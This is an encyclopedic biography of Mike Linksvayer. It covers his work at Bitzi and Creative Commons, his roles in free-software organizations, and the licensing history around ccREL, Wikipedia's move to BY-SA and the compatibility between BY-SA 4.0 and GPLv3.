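# Mike Linksvayer's career: Bitzi, Creative Commons, open-source organizations and GitHub

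## Who is Mike Linksvayer, and what came before Creative Commons?

Mike Linksvayer is an American software engineer who became a policy executive. Linksvayer's earliest dated work was editing and publishing Meta, an electronic magazine, in 1993. In about 2000 Linksvayer co-founded Bitzi, a service that collected information about computer files. Linksvayer then held two senior posts from 2003 to 2012 at Creative Commons, the nonprofit that publishes standard copyright licenses for texts, images and recordings. Since 2015 Linksvayer has worked on public policy at GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Linksvayer has also served on the boards of free-software organizations alongside these jobs.

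| Organization | Title | Start | End | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Editor and publisher | November 1993 (first issue) | – | The magazine's masthead |
| Employers unnamed | Web developer and software engineer | – | by 2003 | Speaker biographies |
| Bitzi | Co-founder | about 2000 | – (site closed 2013) | Linksvayer's weblog |
| Creative Commons | Chief technology officer | April 2003 | April 2007 | Employer's staff page; Linksvayer's profile page |
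| Creative Commons | Vice president | April 2007 | 2012 | Employer's staff page; Linksvayer's profile page |
| Creative Commons | Senior fellow, part-time | April 2012 | – | Employer's staff page |
| Autonomo.us | Co-founder | by 2012 | – | Speaker biography |
| OpenHatch | Board member | by 2013 | – | The organization's website |
| Open Definition Advisory Council | Chair | by 2013 | – | The council's website |
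| Software Freedom Conservancy | Board member | April 2013 | – | The organization's announcement |
| GitHub | Policy posts, now vice president | 2015 | present (2026) | Press reports |

A dash marks a date that the row's source does not give. Some rows are more reliable than others, because a masthead or an announcement from the time fixes a date, whereas speakers usually write their own conference biographies. Two such biographies cover the early years. They are transmediale's *Mike Linksvayer*, from a Berlin festival of art and digital culture, and FOSDEM's *Mike Linksvayer*, from a free-software conference in Brussels. Both describe Bitzi in almost the same words that Linksvayer used in *Post Creative Commons* (2011), a set of personal weblog entries, so the three are best treated as a single source, Linksvayer himself.

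### Free software and public licenses

Copyright covers a program or a photograph from the moment someone makes it, and anyone else who wants to copy or change it generally needs the owner's permission. A public license gives everyone that permission in advance, on stated conditions. Free and open-source software has a license that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Creative Commons licenses give similar permissions for texts, images, recordings and other works, though some don't allow people to publish changed versions or use the work commercially. Some public licenses include copyleft, which Creative Commons calls ShareAlike. It requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same or a compatible license. Works in the public domain need no license, because copyright never applied to them, has expired or has been given up.

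Linux, the operating system that Linus Torvalds began writing in 1991, changed its license in a way that shows what the conditions do. Torvalds told Linux News (1992), a newsletter for early users, that people could share the first versions with their source code but could not charge for them, even to cover the cost of copying. That ban kept Linux from being free software in the sense above, because it restricted how people could share it. Some users asked whether they could run a copying service. With version 0.12, in early 1992, Torvalds dropped the ban and adopted the GNU General Public License, the best-known copyleft license. It lets a company sell Linux on disks as long as buyers get the source code and the same rights.

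Torvalds said he chose the license because Linux already depended heavily on programs released under it. Lars Wirzenius, a fellow student who ran the newsletter, had taken Torvalds to a talk by Richard Stallman, the founder of the GNU project. In *The early days of Linux*, however, Wirzenius (2023) credits the decision to that talk, pressure from contributors and his own nagging.

### Economics, a magazine and the Torvalds interview

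Linksvayer earned a bachelor's degree in economics from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. According to transmediale, the subject "continues to strongly inform his approach", and Linksvayer's weblog shows this influence in small ways. For example, in *Post Creative Commons*, Linksvayer mentions having considered opening a prediction market on whether Wikipedia's editors would delete their article about Linksvayer. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens.

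The publisher's letter in the first issue of Meta dates the idea for the magazine to March 1993. Linksvayer wanted to let readers copy the magazine freely, pay its writers and cover the costs with advertising. According to the letter, this had only just become possible, because programs for viewing formatted documents had improved, modems had become fast and millions of people had started using the Internet. The planned subjects included cryptography, free software, intellectual property and privacy. Linksvayer also wrote reviews for the first issue, and in one he predicted that the 3DO game console would fail against the ordinary PC.

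A line on the magazine's second page allowed anyone to redistribute it "in an unaltered state". This was a simple public license, written ten years before Linksvayer joined Creative Commons, which drafts such licenses. Because it did not let readers change the magazine, the magazine was not free by the definition used for software.

The main feature was an e-mail interview with Torvalds titled "The Choice of a GNU Generation". The issue identifies the interviewer only as "Meta". Linksvayer may well have asked the questions, but the masthead shows only that he published the interview, and transmediale also says he published it.

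Much of the conversation is about how strangers can build software together over a network. Torvalds said that Linux would never have got started without the net and the existing GNU tools. He had written most of the code up to about version 0.12, but by late 1993 only about half was his or closely related to his, and other people had written all of the networking code. He doubted that volunteers would produce ordinary applications in the same way. He said that successful projects usually began with one person who made something usable, which others then improved. They also had to interest programmers, and a word processor had no "glamour". He thought that making Linux run programs written for Windows or commercial Unix had a better chance.

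Torvalds also discussed 386BSD, a rival free version of Unix. He thought its long gaps between releases had led people to duplicate one another's work, and said Linux would probably not exist if 386BSD had been available when he started. He was relaxed about people selling copies of Linux, which the license allowed, and found it "mostly amusing". He hoped to release version 1.0 within a few months, once the networking code was stable. According to Wirzenius, it came out in the spring of 1994.

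transmediale calls this "one of the first interviews" with Torvalds, and the dates support the claim as worded. Linux News had published what it billed as the "first-ever" interview in October 1992, thirteen months earlier, and Wirzenius still describes it as the first. On the other side, the well-known conversation in the opening issue of *Linux Journal* dates from 1994, as that magazine recalled in Linux Journal's *25 Years Later*. Linksvayer's magazine therefore reached Torvalds before version 1.0 and before the trade press that grew up around Linux, though after the newsletter of Torvalds's own circle.

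Little is on record about the years between the magazine and Bitzi. FOSDEM and transmediale both mention that he worked as a web developer and software engineer, but neither names an employer or a project.

### Bitzi and the fingerprint of a file

In January 2011, Linksvayer described Gordon Mohr as a colleague from Bitzi "10 years ago" and called himself "one of his co-founders". According to an October 2004 entry in *Post Bitzi* (2005), the part of Linksvayer's weblog about the company, he had been contributing to Bitzi's site for more than three and a half years, so the service was running by early 2001 and the founders must have started work before that. Robert Kaye, who founded the open music database MusicBrainz, also worked at Bitzi.

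Bitzi, based in San Francisco, addressed a weakness of the file-sharing networks of the time. On a network such as Gnutella, users downloaded files directly from one another's computers and had little besides a file's name to tell them what it contained, so anyone could give a virus the name of a popular song. Bitzi identified each file by a hash of its contents rather than by its name. A hash is a short string of fixed length calculated from a file of any length. The same file always produces the same hash, regardless of its name or location, and changing a single letter inside it produces a completely different one.

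Bitzi's identifier, the "bitprint", joined two hashes. The first came from SHA-1, a standard function with a 160-bit output. The second was the root of a hash tree built with another function, Tiger. To build the tree, a program cuts the file into small blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until one value, the root, remains. A downloader who has the intermediate values can check each part of a large file as it arrives.

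Users ran a small open-source program called the Bitcollider to compute the bitprint and extract facts about the file. They sent these to the site, where others could correct them, add comments and rate the file as good or dangerous. The collected data carried a Creative Commons ShareAlike license, so anyone could reuse it on copyleft terms.

*Post Bitzi* describes how this worked in practice. The blogger Neil Turner, who had once lost a hard-to-find dance track in a disk failure, submitted his copy to Bitzi so that he and his readers could find that exact file again. Linksvayer searched for the file and, after a few attempts, found two computers on Gnutella that offered it. The file-sharing program Morpheus built in a lookup that let users right-click on a search result to see Bitzi's ratings before downloading. One file turned up under whatever name a user searched for, and thirty people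 had reported it as dangerous or misleading while one had recommended it.

The writer Derek Slater objected that people could fake Bitzi's data just as they faked files, and Linksvayer agreed that a concerted campaign of false ratings "would work, at least for awhile".

In August 2004, a rumor that someone had found a SHA-1 collision, meaning two different files with the same hash, raised doubts about Bitzi's hashes. Linksvayer answered that Bitzi relied on something harder to break. By brute force, finding *some* pair of files that share a 160-bit hash takes about 2^80 attempts, while finding a file to match one *given* hash takes about 2^160. An attacker who wants to pass off a virus as somebody else's song has to match a given hash. The answer is right for files that other people made, but it does not cover an attacker who prepares a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash,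 collects good ratings for the harmless one and then swaps them. Bitzi's second hash, Tiger, which Linksvayer called "an insurance policy", helped here because the two files would have had to share a Tiger hash as well.

Exact matching also had a drawback. If two people copied the same song from the same disc with different settings, their files had unrelated hashes. Kaye's MusicBrainz used acoustic fingerprints, which are computed from the sound and can identify a song across different files. Linksvayer, who stood in for Kaye at a meeting on music data in Palo Alto in October 2004, thought such fingerprints were fragile. They sometimes matched the wrong song or missed the right one, and the version MusicBrainz used was proprietary and needed a central server.

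By that autumn the company had gone into what Linksvayer called "hibernation", and development was moving at "a bear in winter's pace". The weblog gives no date or cause for this. That October Linksvayer became the site's top-ranked contributor. He called the honor "dubious" and attributed it to neglect of the site, saying that keener users would have stayed if it had added more new features. The website remained online until December 31, 2013.

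### The magnet link and its inventor

Bitzi's most lasting product is a kind of link. An ordinary web link gives the location of a file and fails when the file moves. A magnet link gives the file's hash and leaves the finding to a program on the user's computer. The MAGNET-URI Project, which published the format, offered this sample:

`magnet:?xt=urn:sha1:YNCKHTQCWBTRNJIV4WNAE52SJUQCZO5C`

| Piece | Meaning |
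|---|---|
| `magnet:` | The type of link. A browser uses it to choose a program, just as `mailto:` opens a mail program. |
| `?` | The start of a list of parameters, as in a web search address. |
| `xt=` | "Exact topic": the identifier of the wanted file follows. |
| `urn:` | Uniform Resource Name, a name that contains no location. |
| `sha1:` | The hash function that produced the string after it. |
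| `YNCK…ZO5C` | The hash, in 32 letters and digits. Each stands for 5 bits, which makes SHA-1's 160. |

A file-sharing program that receives this link searches its network for computers that hold a file with that hash and downloads the file from one or more of them. It then computes the hash of the downloaded file and discards the file if the hashes differ. Many magnet links also include `&dn=` followed by a display name, which is there for the reader and is not used in the check.

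Magnet links were originally meant for more than file sharing. SourceForge's *magnet uri* describes an open standard for connecting websites with "locally-running utilities". The project demonstrated this with a small program that ran invisibly on the user's machine. A web page could detect the program and offer it as a way to handle the link.

Gordon Mohr, a co-founder of Bitzi, probably invented magnet links, though some biographies credit the company, which can leave the impression that Linksvayer invented them. The clearest attribution to a person is in Decentralized Web Summit's *Gordon Mohr* (2018), a speaker biography that calls Mohr "the originator of the 'magnet' link". Mohr probably supplied that text, so it is not independent evidence, but there is no rival claim and it is consistent with the credit to Bitzi. IANA's *Resource Identifier (RI) Scheme name* (2012), an entry in the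 Internet's central registry of link types, lists the "Magnet-URI Project" as creator. The only person it names is Dave Thaler, who filed the form about a decade after the format appeared. The biographies of Linksvayer at transmediale and FOSDEM do not mention magnet links, which would be an odd omission if he had invented them.

Linksvayer's documented work on magnet links is more modest and came later. In March 2005 *Post Bitzi* announced a small PHP library with a function that builds a magnet link from a file's hashes, name and address. A few websites were already using versions of the code, including ccMixter, a site for sharing and remixing music under Creative Commons licenses. By then Linksvayer had been chief technology officer of Creative Commons for almost two years.

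## What did Linksvayer do at Creative Commons from 2003 to 2012?

Creative Commons launched its licenses in December 2002 and hired Linksvayer as chief technology officer in April 2003. He became vice president in April 2007. The vice president "manages core programs and operations", according to a biography from the Open Knowledge Foundation, a group that promotes open data. Nathan Yergler followed Linksvayer as chief technology officer and served until 2011. Yergler had written small programs for Creative Commons before joining its staff as a software engineer on July 1, 2004. He wrote in *Becoming Common* that "Mike" offered him that job.

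In spring 2012 Linksvayer became a part-time senior fellow, whose role was to advise on research, technology and strategy. The organization's staff page dated the change to April. Chief executive Cathy Casserly and board chair Joi Ito announced it on May 22. In *June 2012 Life Update (part 1)* (2012), a staff developer wrote that Yergler had left about a year before and that Linksvayer had stepped back more slowly.

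Casserly and Ito name only two posts that Linksvayer held at Creative Commons, chief technology officer and vice president. Creative Commons (2012) also called him a "former CC VP" when it reported that its board had passed a resolution in his honor that September. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is wrong to list him as a former executive director of Creative Commons in its 2025 profile.

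### Three layers of a license

Every Creative Commons license exists in three forms. The legal code is the license itself, written for lawyers and courts. The deed is a short summary in plain language. The third form is a machine-readable statement that lets search engines find reusable works. Yergler and Adida showed all three side by side in *An Introduction to ccREL and The Use of Semantic Technology*.

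This design predated Linksvayer's appointment. The organization had settled on a data format by fall 2001. Its founder, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, recalled in a tribute after Aaron Swartz's death that Swartz had helped design the "code layer" as a teenager.

Linksvayer's early work was to make the layers usable. The fullest account of this work is a tribute by Glenn Otis Brown, a former executive director, on the Creative Commons weblog (Creative Commons, 2005). Brown called him "the force behind" the translated deeds and the multilingual web form on which authors choose a license, and mentioned the Finnish and Dutch versions. He also credited Linksvayer with the organization's busiest mailing list, which dealt with machine-readable data, and with the decision to base its search engine on Nutch, an open-source search program. Creative Commons (2004) had said that Neeru Paharia, one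 of its first employees, directed the search engine's development.

### ccREL: a license that programs can read

The machine-readable layer had a flaw from the start. An author filled in a questionnaire on the Creative Commons site and received code to paste into a web page as an HTML comment, which browsers do not display. The page then stated its license once for people and once for programs, and the two statements could come to disagree. Millions of pages carried such code by 2008, but developers had no uniform way to read it.

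Hal Abelson, Ben Adida, Linksvayer and Yergler (2008) set out a replacement, the Creative Commons Rights Expression Language, in *ccREL*. *Creative Commons promotes standard license expression*, an article on Linux.com, identifies Abelson as a member of the board and Adida as a member of the technical advisory board. The specification does not specify what each of the four contributed.

ccREL breaks licensing information into statements of three parts: a subject, a property and a value. This is the scheme of the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the Web. Suppose that a photographer called Ana Ruiz puts a picture online under the Attribution-ShareAlike license, or BY-SA, which requires credit and is copyleft. Her page could contain this:

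```html
<div about="harbor.jpg">
  Photo by <a property="cc:attributionName"
  rel="cc:attributionURL" href="/ana">Ana Ruiz</a>, under a
  <a rel="license"
  href="//creativecommons.org/licenses/by-sa/3.0/">BY-SA license</a>.
</div>
```

A visitor sees one sentence, "Photo by Ana Ruiz, under a BY-SA license", with two links. A program also reads the labels inside the angle brackets. The word `about` gives the subject, `rel` turns a link into a statement, and `property` does the same for a piece of text. (A line elsewhere on the page, left out here, explains that `cc:` refers to the Creative Commons vocabulary.) The program extracts three statements:

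| Subject | Property | Value |
|---|---|---|
| harbor.jpg | License | BY-SA 3.0 |
| harbor.jpg | Name to credit | Ana Ruiz |
| harbor.jpg | Address to credit | Ana Ruiz's page |

A search engine can then follow the license link to the deed, where Creative Commons publishes the terms in the same format. The BY-SA terms permit copying, distribution and adaptation, and do not prohibit commercial use. They require credit, a license notice and ShareAlike. If someone searches for pictures to adapt and sell, the engine can include this one with its credit line and leave out a picture whose license forbids commercial use. This works even if both pictures are on the same page, because each statement is linked to a specific picture. Flickr, which hosted about 50 million Creative Commons images in October 2007, marked only the license link, a method that failed on pages with several images.

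The engine still has to rely on the page's license markup, which doesn't prove ownership. Anyone can attach a license to someone else's photograph.

Files shared by e-mail or on file-sharing networks need another method because they have no page around them. For these, ccREL specifies putting the address of a web page inside the file, and putting the license on that page next to the file's SHA-1 hash. A program follows the address and checks its own copy against the hash. The hash cannot go inside the file because adding it would change the file's hash. The page's owner takes responsibility for the claim. The hash appears in the same `urn:sha1:` form as in a magnet link, which recalls Bitzi, though any of the four authors could have proposed it.

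### How RDFa became a standard

The markup in the example is called RDFa. When Creative Commons launched, the W3C had no standard for putting RDF into an ordinary web page. Creative Commons began working with the W3C on one in 2004. In 2005, the group in charge of XHTML, a stricter form of HTML, introduced a "license" property. Creative Commons then dropped its own version and published a statement that the two were equivalent, so programs could still read the older pages. According to the ccREL specification, the W3C designed RDFa "with Creative Commons' input". RDFa became a W3C Recommendation, the consortium's term for a finished standard, in October 2008.

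ccREL itself has a lower status. The W3C published it on August 20, 2008 as a Member Submission, as Cover Pages' *W3C Member Submission for Creative Commons Rights Expression Language (ccREL)* (2008) reported. A submission is a member's proposal, and publication does not make it a standard. Only members can make one, and Brown had named W3C membership among the things that Linksvayer brought about.

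Casserly and Ito put RDFa first in their list of what Linksvayer had "helped to" do. "Helped" is probably the right word. He co-wrote a specification built on RDFa and was a manager of the organization that pushed for it, but the evidence doesn't show that he designed RDFa.

### Wikipedia's change of license

Wikipedia started before the Creative Commons licenses existed, as Open Access News' *Wikipedia can be re-licensed CC* (2008) explained, so it adopted the GNU Free Documentation License (GFDL), which Richard Stallman's Free Software Foundation had written for software manuals. The GFDL and BY-SA are both copyleft, so anyone who merged a Wikipedia article with a BY-SA text was required by each license to release the result under that same license. In his 2009 entries in *Post Creative Commons*, Linksvayer called such incompatible licenses "kryptonite to the efficacy of copyleft".

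Wikipedia's contributors own the copyright in what they write, so the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, could not switch licenses on its own. But the contributors had released their text under version 1.2 of the GFDL "or later versions". If the Free Software Foundation published a new version that allowed a move to BY-SA, the permission would cover everything already written. Wikimedia's board asked for such a version in late November 2007, and Linksvayer reported the request on the Creative Commons weblog on December 1.

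The Free Software Foundation released version 1.3 of the GFDL on November 3, 2008. Creative Commons' *Wikipedia/CC news* (2008) welcomed it as a crucial step and summarized the terms. A wiki could republish its GFDL text under BY-SA until August 1, 2009. Text from elsewhere qualified only if it was in the wiki before November 1, 2008. The Signpost's *GFDL 1.3* (2008) explained that this cutoff kept people from carrying any GFDL document into a wiki just to change its license. The site's operator, not individual users, decided whether to switch.

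Creative Commons' *Wikipedia licensing Q&A posted* quoted an open letter in which Stallman pointed out that a wiki making the move would be trusting Creative Commons rather than the Free Software Foundation. The two organizations were on good terms, though. In March 2009 Stallman presented Creative Commons with the foundation's award for a project of social benefit, and Linksvayer and a colleague, Asheesh Laroia, accepted it.

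The vote ran from April 12 to May 3, 2009 and was open to anyone who had made at least 25 edits to a Wikimedia project before March 15. Phoebe (2009), in *Licensing vote results announced, resolution passed*, reported 17,462 valid votes: 13,242 in favor (75.8%), 1,829 against (10.5%) and 2,391 with no opinion (13.7%). Excluding those with no opinion, 87.9% were in favor. Support below 50% would have sent the proposal back to the community. Wikimedia's board approved it unanimously within a day of the results, and by June 30 all Wikimedia wikis had adopted the new license. The wikis also kept the GFDL, except for pages that included outside BY-SA text, which could be offered only under BY-SA.

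Linksvayer's documented part in this was to explain the change and argue for it. He wrote about it on the Creative Commons weblog and urged Wikipedia's editors to vote on his own weblog. Casserly and Ito say he helped to "migrate Wikipedia to BY-SA", which may include work behind the scenes. Creative Commons' *Board Reports/2009-07* (2009) records a July 2009 resolution thanking Stallman, Wikipedia's founder Jimmy Wales, Abelson, Lessig, the Free Software Foundation and Wikimedia, and crediting Abelson and Lessig with "bringing the parties together". The resolution doesn't name Linksvayer, but boards often leave their own staff out of such thanks, so the omission is weak evidence that he wasn't involved. Still, no source places him in the negotiations.

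He thought harder than most about how to tell whether the change had worked. In May 2009 he listed several effects that researchers could measure, such as how many Wikipedia articles came to include outside BY-SA text. He expected this effect to take years and to matter least. He thought a more important sign would be a large project dropping its ban on commercial use and citing compatibility with Wikipedia as the reason. He had also opened a play-money prediction market on whether Wikipedia would adopt the license by August 1. Its price stayed at 56% after the vote results came out, so he concluded that nobody was paying attention to it.

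That September three interviewers for Wikimedia asked him what the new license would change. *Interview with: Mike Linksvayer*, the notes by JohnF, TylerT and Laura231 (2009), reports that he doubted it would affect editors, who already agreed to release their work each time they saved a page. He expected the benefit to go to people who reused the text, because BY-SA was more familiar to them and let them link to the license, while the GFDL made them include a copy. He estimated that about 250 million works were under Creative Commons licenses, but warned that any count would include some works twice and miss others.

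### Tools for the public domain

Creative Commons also made two tools for the public domain. CC0, released in 2009, lets an author give up copyright in a work. In countries where the law does not allow that, CC0 serves as a license with no conditions. The Public Domain Mark, released in 2010, is a label for works already free of known copyright, such as very old books, and does not change their legal status.

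Linksvayer was vice president when both came out. Casserly and Ito credit him with helping to build legal tools that "grow our valuable public domain", but they do not say what he contributed to either. His personal enthusiasm is easier to document. In *April 1 birthday gifts*, Linksvayer (2013) dedicated everything he had ever published to the public domain, unless stated otherwise, with a single sentence on his weblog.

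### Colleagues' praise and Linksvayer's criticism

Brown's tribute to Linksvayer in April 2005 was one of a series about colleagues. *Posts by glenn*, the list of Brown's weblog entries, shows that he was leaving for a job at Google. He wrote that if Creative Commons was a band, "then Mike's the drummer", meaning someone whose steadiness outsiders rarely notice. Linksvayer had arrived as the organization was turning from a loose network of contractors into a real employer, and "brought stability from the get-go". Brown thought Linksvayer knew the details of the licenses as well as anyone, and admired his willingness to tell people when they were talking nonsense.

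Casserly and Ito described him in similar terms seven years later. They called him a "jack of all trades" and "the primary voice of reason and forward thinking" at Creative Commons, and thanked him for his "exaggerated skepticism". Their long list of his contributions includes building translation tools and fundraising software, training interns and supporting affiliates abroad. Both texts are farewells by people who had worked with him, and farewells rarely mention failures, so they are better evidence of what he worked on than of how well it went. They do agree about his temperament. The developer who wrote about his departure in June 2012 called him a friend and mentor.

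In February 2013, Linksvayer wrote on his weblog that he criticized some of Creative Commons' licenses, though he attributed their existence mostly to "a lack of vision on the part of free software activists". He also objected to a separate copyleft license for databases that the Open Knowledge Foundation had created, and called its existence "mostly Creative Commons' fault". He did not explain either charge there or name the Creative Commons licenses he criticized.

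While still vice president, Linksvayer told Wikimedia's interviewers that the most popular Creative Commons licenses were more restrictive than Wikipedia's. His remarks from 2009 suggest that he meant the licenses that forbid commercial use or adaptation. He said he hoped Wikipedia's example would encourage other projects to be more open. He advised Wikimedia to refuse even useful material if it was under closed terms, arguing that refusing it would lead more people to release their work openly in the long run.

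This stemmed from a disagreement about copyright itself. Creative Commons presented its licenses as a middle way, under the slogan "some rights reserved", which Brown had coined. By April 2012, when he gave up the vice presidency, Linksvayer was calling copyright "copyrestriction" on his blog and arguing that public policy should require people to share some kinds of information, including software source code. In January 2013 he described even abolishing copyright as a moderate reform by comparison.

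## What part did Linksvayer play in free and open-source software organizations?

Linksvayer began volunteering for free-software organizations in 2008, while he was vice president of Creative Commons, and continued some of this work after joining GitHub. Most of his volunteer work concerned governance and licensing.

### Autonomo.us and programs on other people's servers

Autonomo.us was a working group on users' freedom when they use a browser to reach a program running on a company's server. The GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft license, requires anyone who distributes a changed program to supply its source code. But a company that only runs the program on its own server isn't distributing it, so it can keep its changes private.

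Bradley Kühn, a free-software activist, had thought of a remedy in 2002 that became the Affero GPL, a license that requires the company to offer the source code to people who use the program over a network. In *Autonomo.us Computing*, Kühn (2008) admitted that he had naively expected this clause to solve the problem. The source code doesn't help much if a service shuts down and its users lose their data.

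On March 16, 2008, Linksvayer attended a Free Software Foundation meeting on software freedom in network services. The participants kept working together and launched Autonomo.us on July 14 with a manifesto, the Franklin Street Statement, named after the foundation's address. The text, which P2P Foundation's *Franklin Street Statement on Freedom and Network Services* reproduces, acknowledges that network services make it easier to deploy programs and collaborate, but warns that the move to central servers "has powerful effects on software freedom and user autonomy".

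Kühn reported that the foundation had officially endorsed the group. The same day, Linksvayer wrote on his weblog (*Archive for July, 2008*, 2008) that the foundation had not yet endorsed the group's statement. Both can be right, since the foundation could endorse the group without endorsing its statement.

In 2006, Linksvayer had proposed that services publish their source code, let users export their private data and put jointly created data under an open license. The statement included all of this, but he declined credit because others had made the same points long before. He had also suggested that some services should have a nonprofit mission. The group discussed how services should be governed but reached no conclusion.

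The statement advised people to use free programs on their own computers where possible, which one critic, Brian Rowe, called "near Luddite talk". Linksvayer replied that such programs could still communicate with one another directly, and that a person's "own computer" should often include a virtual machine under that person's control. Another critic, Wes Felter, said the statement had a lot about licenses and little about privacy. Linksvayer conceded the point but said plenty of other people were working on privacy. He suspected that writing software and persuading service providers would matter far more than the statement.

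transmediale calls him a co-founder of Autonomo.us who was still active in it. There is no record of when he stopped.

### The Software Freedom Conservancy

A group of volunteers who write a program together usually has no legal existence, so it can't easily hold money or sign contracts. The Software Freedom Conservancy is a charity that does these things for its member projects, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. It also enforces the GPL against companies that violate it.

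Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity, appointed Linksvayer to its board on April 23, 2013, according to its announcement *Conservancy Formalizes its Evaluation Committee and Appoints a New Director* (2013). He was already on its Evaluation Committee, which had until then only advised on which projects to admit. The board now let the committee approve applications and authorize the staff to negotiate sponsorship agreements. As a director, Linksvayer helped oversee the executive director, Kühn, who was the only director with a salary.

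Linksvayer also drafted a tutorial on the Creative Commons ShareAlike licenses, *Detailed Analysis of the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike Licenses* (2014), for the Conservancy's guide to copyleft. He recorded a video endorsing the charity at the end of that year. In late 2015 he backed its fundraising campaign in *Post Open Hardware*, also on his weblog, where he wrote that it needed 2,500 supporters to take on new enforcement work. The Conservancy was then funding a lawsuit against the software company VMware.

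It is unclear when he left the board, and neither he nor the Conservancy appears to have given a reason. A speaker biography for a 2021 OECD event suggests that he was still a director then, because it mentions his volunteer work on the board before describing what he did "previously" at Creative Commons. This is weak evidence, since speakers often reuse old biographies. Software Freedom Conservancy's undated *Directors* page lists five current board members, and he is not among them. No source connects his departure with the Conservancy's dispute with GitHub, his employer.

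### OpenHatch, AcaWiki and the Open Definition

OpenHatch helped newcomers start contributing to open-source projects, partly through Open Source Comes to Campus, a series of hands-on workshops at universities. Linksvayer was on its board by April 2013 and still there in September 2015. He also served on the board of AcaWiki, a website for summaries of academic papers. Software Freedom Conservancy's *update linksvayer bio* replaced his Conservancy biography after he had become policy director at GitHub. The new version still lists both posts, so he seems to have kept them for a while after changing jobs. There is no record of what he did on either board.

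More is known about his work on the Open Definition, which the Open Knowledge Foundation publishes. It adapts the standard definition of open-source software to data, texts and other works, and its Advisory Council judges whether licenses meet it. A license that forbids commercial use, for example, does not qualify. In *Post Public Domain* (Linksvayer, 2013), he wrote that he had been on the council for most of its existence and had become its chair that year. The updated Conservancy biography describes him only as a member, so he had given up the chair by then.

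Linksvayer had once privately made fun of the foundation for its "half-baked projects". He now said he had been wrong, and credited its success partly to having a definition of what it was trying to achieve. He still thought it was too detached from open-source software. In *Post Intellectual Protectionism* (2012), he argued that governments that publish open data need open-source tools to do it cheaply, or they become dependent on software vendors and less able to help one another.

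### Version 4.0 and the GPL

Creative Commons released version 4.0 of its licenses on November 26, 2013, after two years of drafting and consultation. Its affiliates had adapted version 3.0 to the laws of more than 35 jurisdictions, but Creative Commons (2013) presented the new version as ready for use worldwide. Diane Peters led the work, and Linksvayer, by then a part-time senior fellow, was an adviser. In the interview *Learn About Creative Commons Licensing This Year with Mike Linksvayer* (Menegakis, 2015), he said that version 4.0 and compatibility with other licenses had been his main concerns in that role.

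On the day Creative Commons released its 4.0 licenses, Linksvayer told his weblog's readers to skip all six and use CC0, which waives copyright altogether. He thought nobody knew what "noncommercial" meant, and that authors would get credit wherever credit was useful. When one reader accused him of asking people to give up even the right to attribution, he asked what harm CC0 had done to anyone who had used it. Members of the Debian project pointed out that Creative Commons discouraged using CC0 for software. Linksvayer (2013) explained in *Creative Commons 4.0 licenses published* that he had meant it for works such as texts and images, and said that no Creative Commons license should be used for programs.

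The same post urged Creative Commons to finish making its copyleft license, BY-SA, compatible with the GPL. The two licenses conflicted, as BY-SA and Wikipedia's old license had, so nobody could combine material under both in a single work. This was a particular problem for games, where pictures, music and code can be hard to separate. In *Compatibility open issue #3*, a post to the Creative Commons mailing list, Arne (2014) complained that he had to either give up copyleft or put even his art and music under the GPL, which suited them poorly. Linksvayer joined the discussion that May.

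Creative Commons and the Free Software Foundation proposed a solution on January 29, 2015. *BY-SA compatibility proposal* (Pearson, 2015) opened the public discussion, which ran until April 2. On October 8, Creative Commons declared that people could adapt BY-SA 4.0 material and release their contributions under version 3 of the GPL (GPLv3).

Suppose that an artist publishes a drawing of a castle under BY-SA 4.0. A programmer adds towers to it and builds the result into a GPLv3 game, in such a way that players can't easily tell the picture from the code. According to Creative Commons' *ShareAlike compatibility*, the rules work like this:

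| Person | What the person may or must do |
|---|---|
| Programmer | Must credit the artist and note the changes. May license the towers under GPLv3. |
| Player who copies or changes the game | May satisfy both licenses by following GPLv3 alone. |
| Someone who copies the original drawing | Follows BY-SA, because the artist's license has not changed. |
| Artist who wants the towers for a BY-SA poster | Needs the programmer's permission, because GPLv3 does not allow its material to move to BY-SA. |

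The GPL also requires the programmer to provide source, which BY-SA does not. It defines source as the form of a work that people prefer for making changes, which for a drawing might be a file with separate layers. If the artist published only a flat image and the programmer can't produce an editable version, the programmer can't use GPLv3 for the towers. The programmer must also specify version 3, since the declaration doesn't cover later versions of the GPL.

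The main objection to the plan concerned the last row of the table. One participant in the mailing-list discussion imagined a musician whose work a game developer extends and puts under the GPL. The musician could not then build on the new music under BY-SA, even though much of it was the musician's own. The objection is correct, but without the declaration, the developer would have needed separate permission from the musician to merge the music into the game. Creative Commons advised people to use the option only where content and code were hard to tell apart, and otherwise to keep the original license.

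Linksvayer almost certainly wrote Creative Commons' announcement, *CC BY-SA 4.0 now one-way compatible with GPLv3* (2015). It is the first entry in *Posts by mike*, an author archive on the organization's website that also contains posts from his time as vice president. HUP, a Hungarian technology site, reported in *A Creative Commons BY-SA 4.0 licenc egyirányú kompatibilis lett a GPLv3-mal* (2015) that he announced the change for Creative Commons. The announcement uses "we" for the organization throughout, so it also states the organization's position.

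### How culture differs from software

Linksvayer gave five talks in 2008 comparing the free-software movement with the free-culture movement, which seeks similar freedoms for texts, music and other works. He turned the talks into an essay, *Free Culture in Relation to Software Freedom*, for *Free Beer* (2009), a book by speakers at a Swedish conference.

The essay begins by discussing reuse. A programmer who needs to display web pages has a compelling reason to use an existing program, because writing another would take enormous effort. That code is useless to someone writing a printer driver. A film-maker who needs music could use any of many existing pieces or commission a new one, and nobody would question the choice.

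Software also needs maintenance. An abandoned program develops security holes and stops working with newer formats, while an old novel remains readable. Access to source code is all or nothing, whereas a musician can do something even with a poor recording. For these reasons, people in different organizations have more to gain from working together on one program than on one song. Linksvayer made an exception for wikis, which go stale or fill with spam if nobody looks after them.

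He used these differences to examine the Creative Commons licenses that forbid adaptation or commercial use. About two thirds of works under public licenses had such terms. Free-software programmers had rejected similar restrictions, but Linksvayer thought they might do less harm in culture, where people have less need to adapt any particular work. The restrictions might even help by attracting authors who would otherwise not have used a public license. But some authors might have chosen a free license if no restrictive one had been available. He didn't know which effect was larger and hoped that social scientists would test it.

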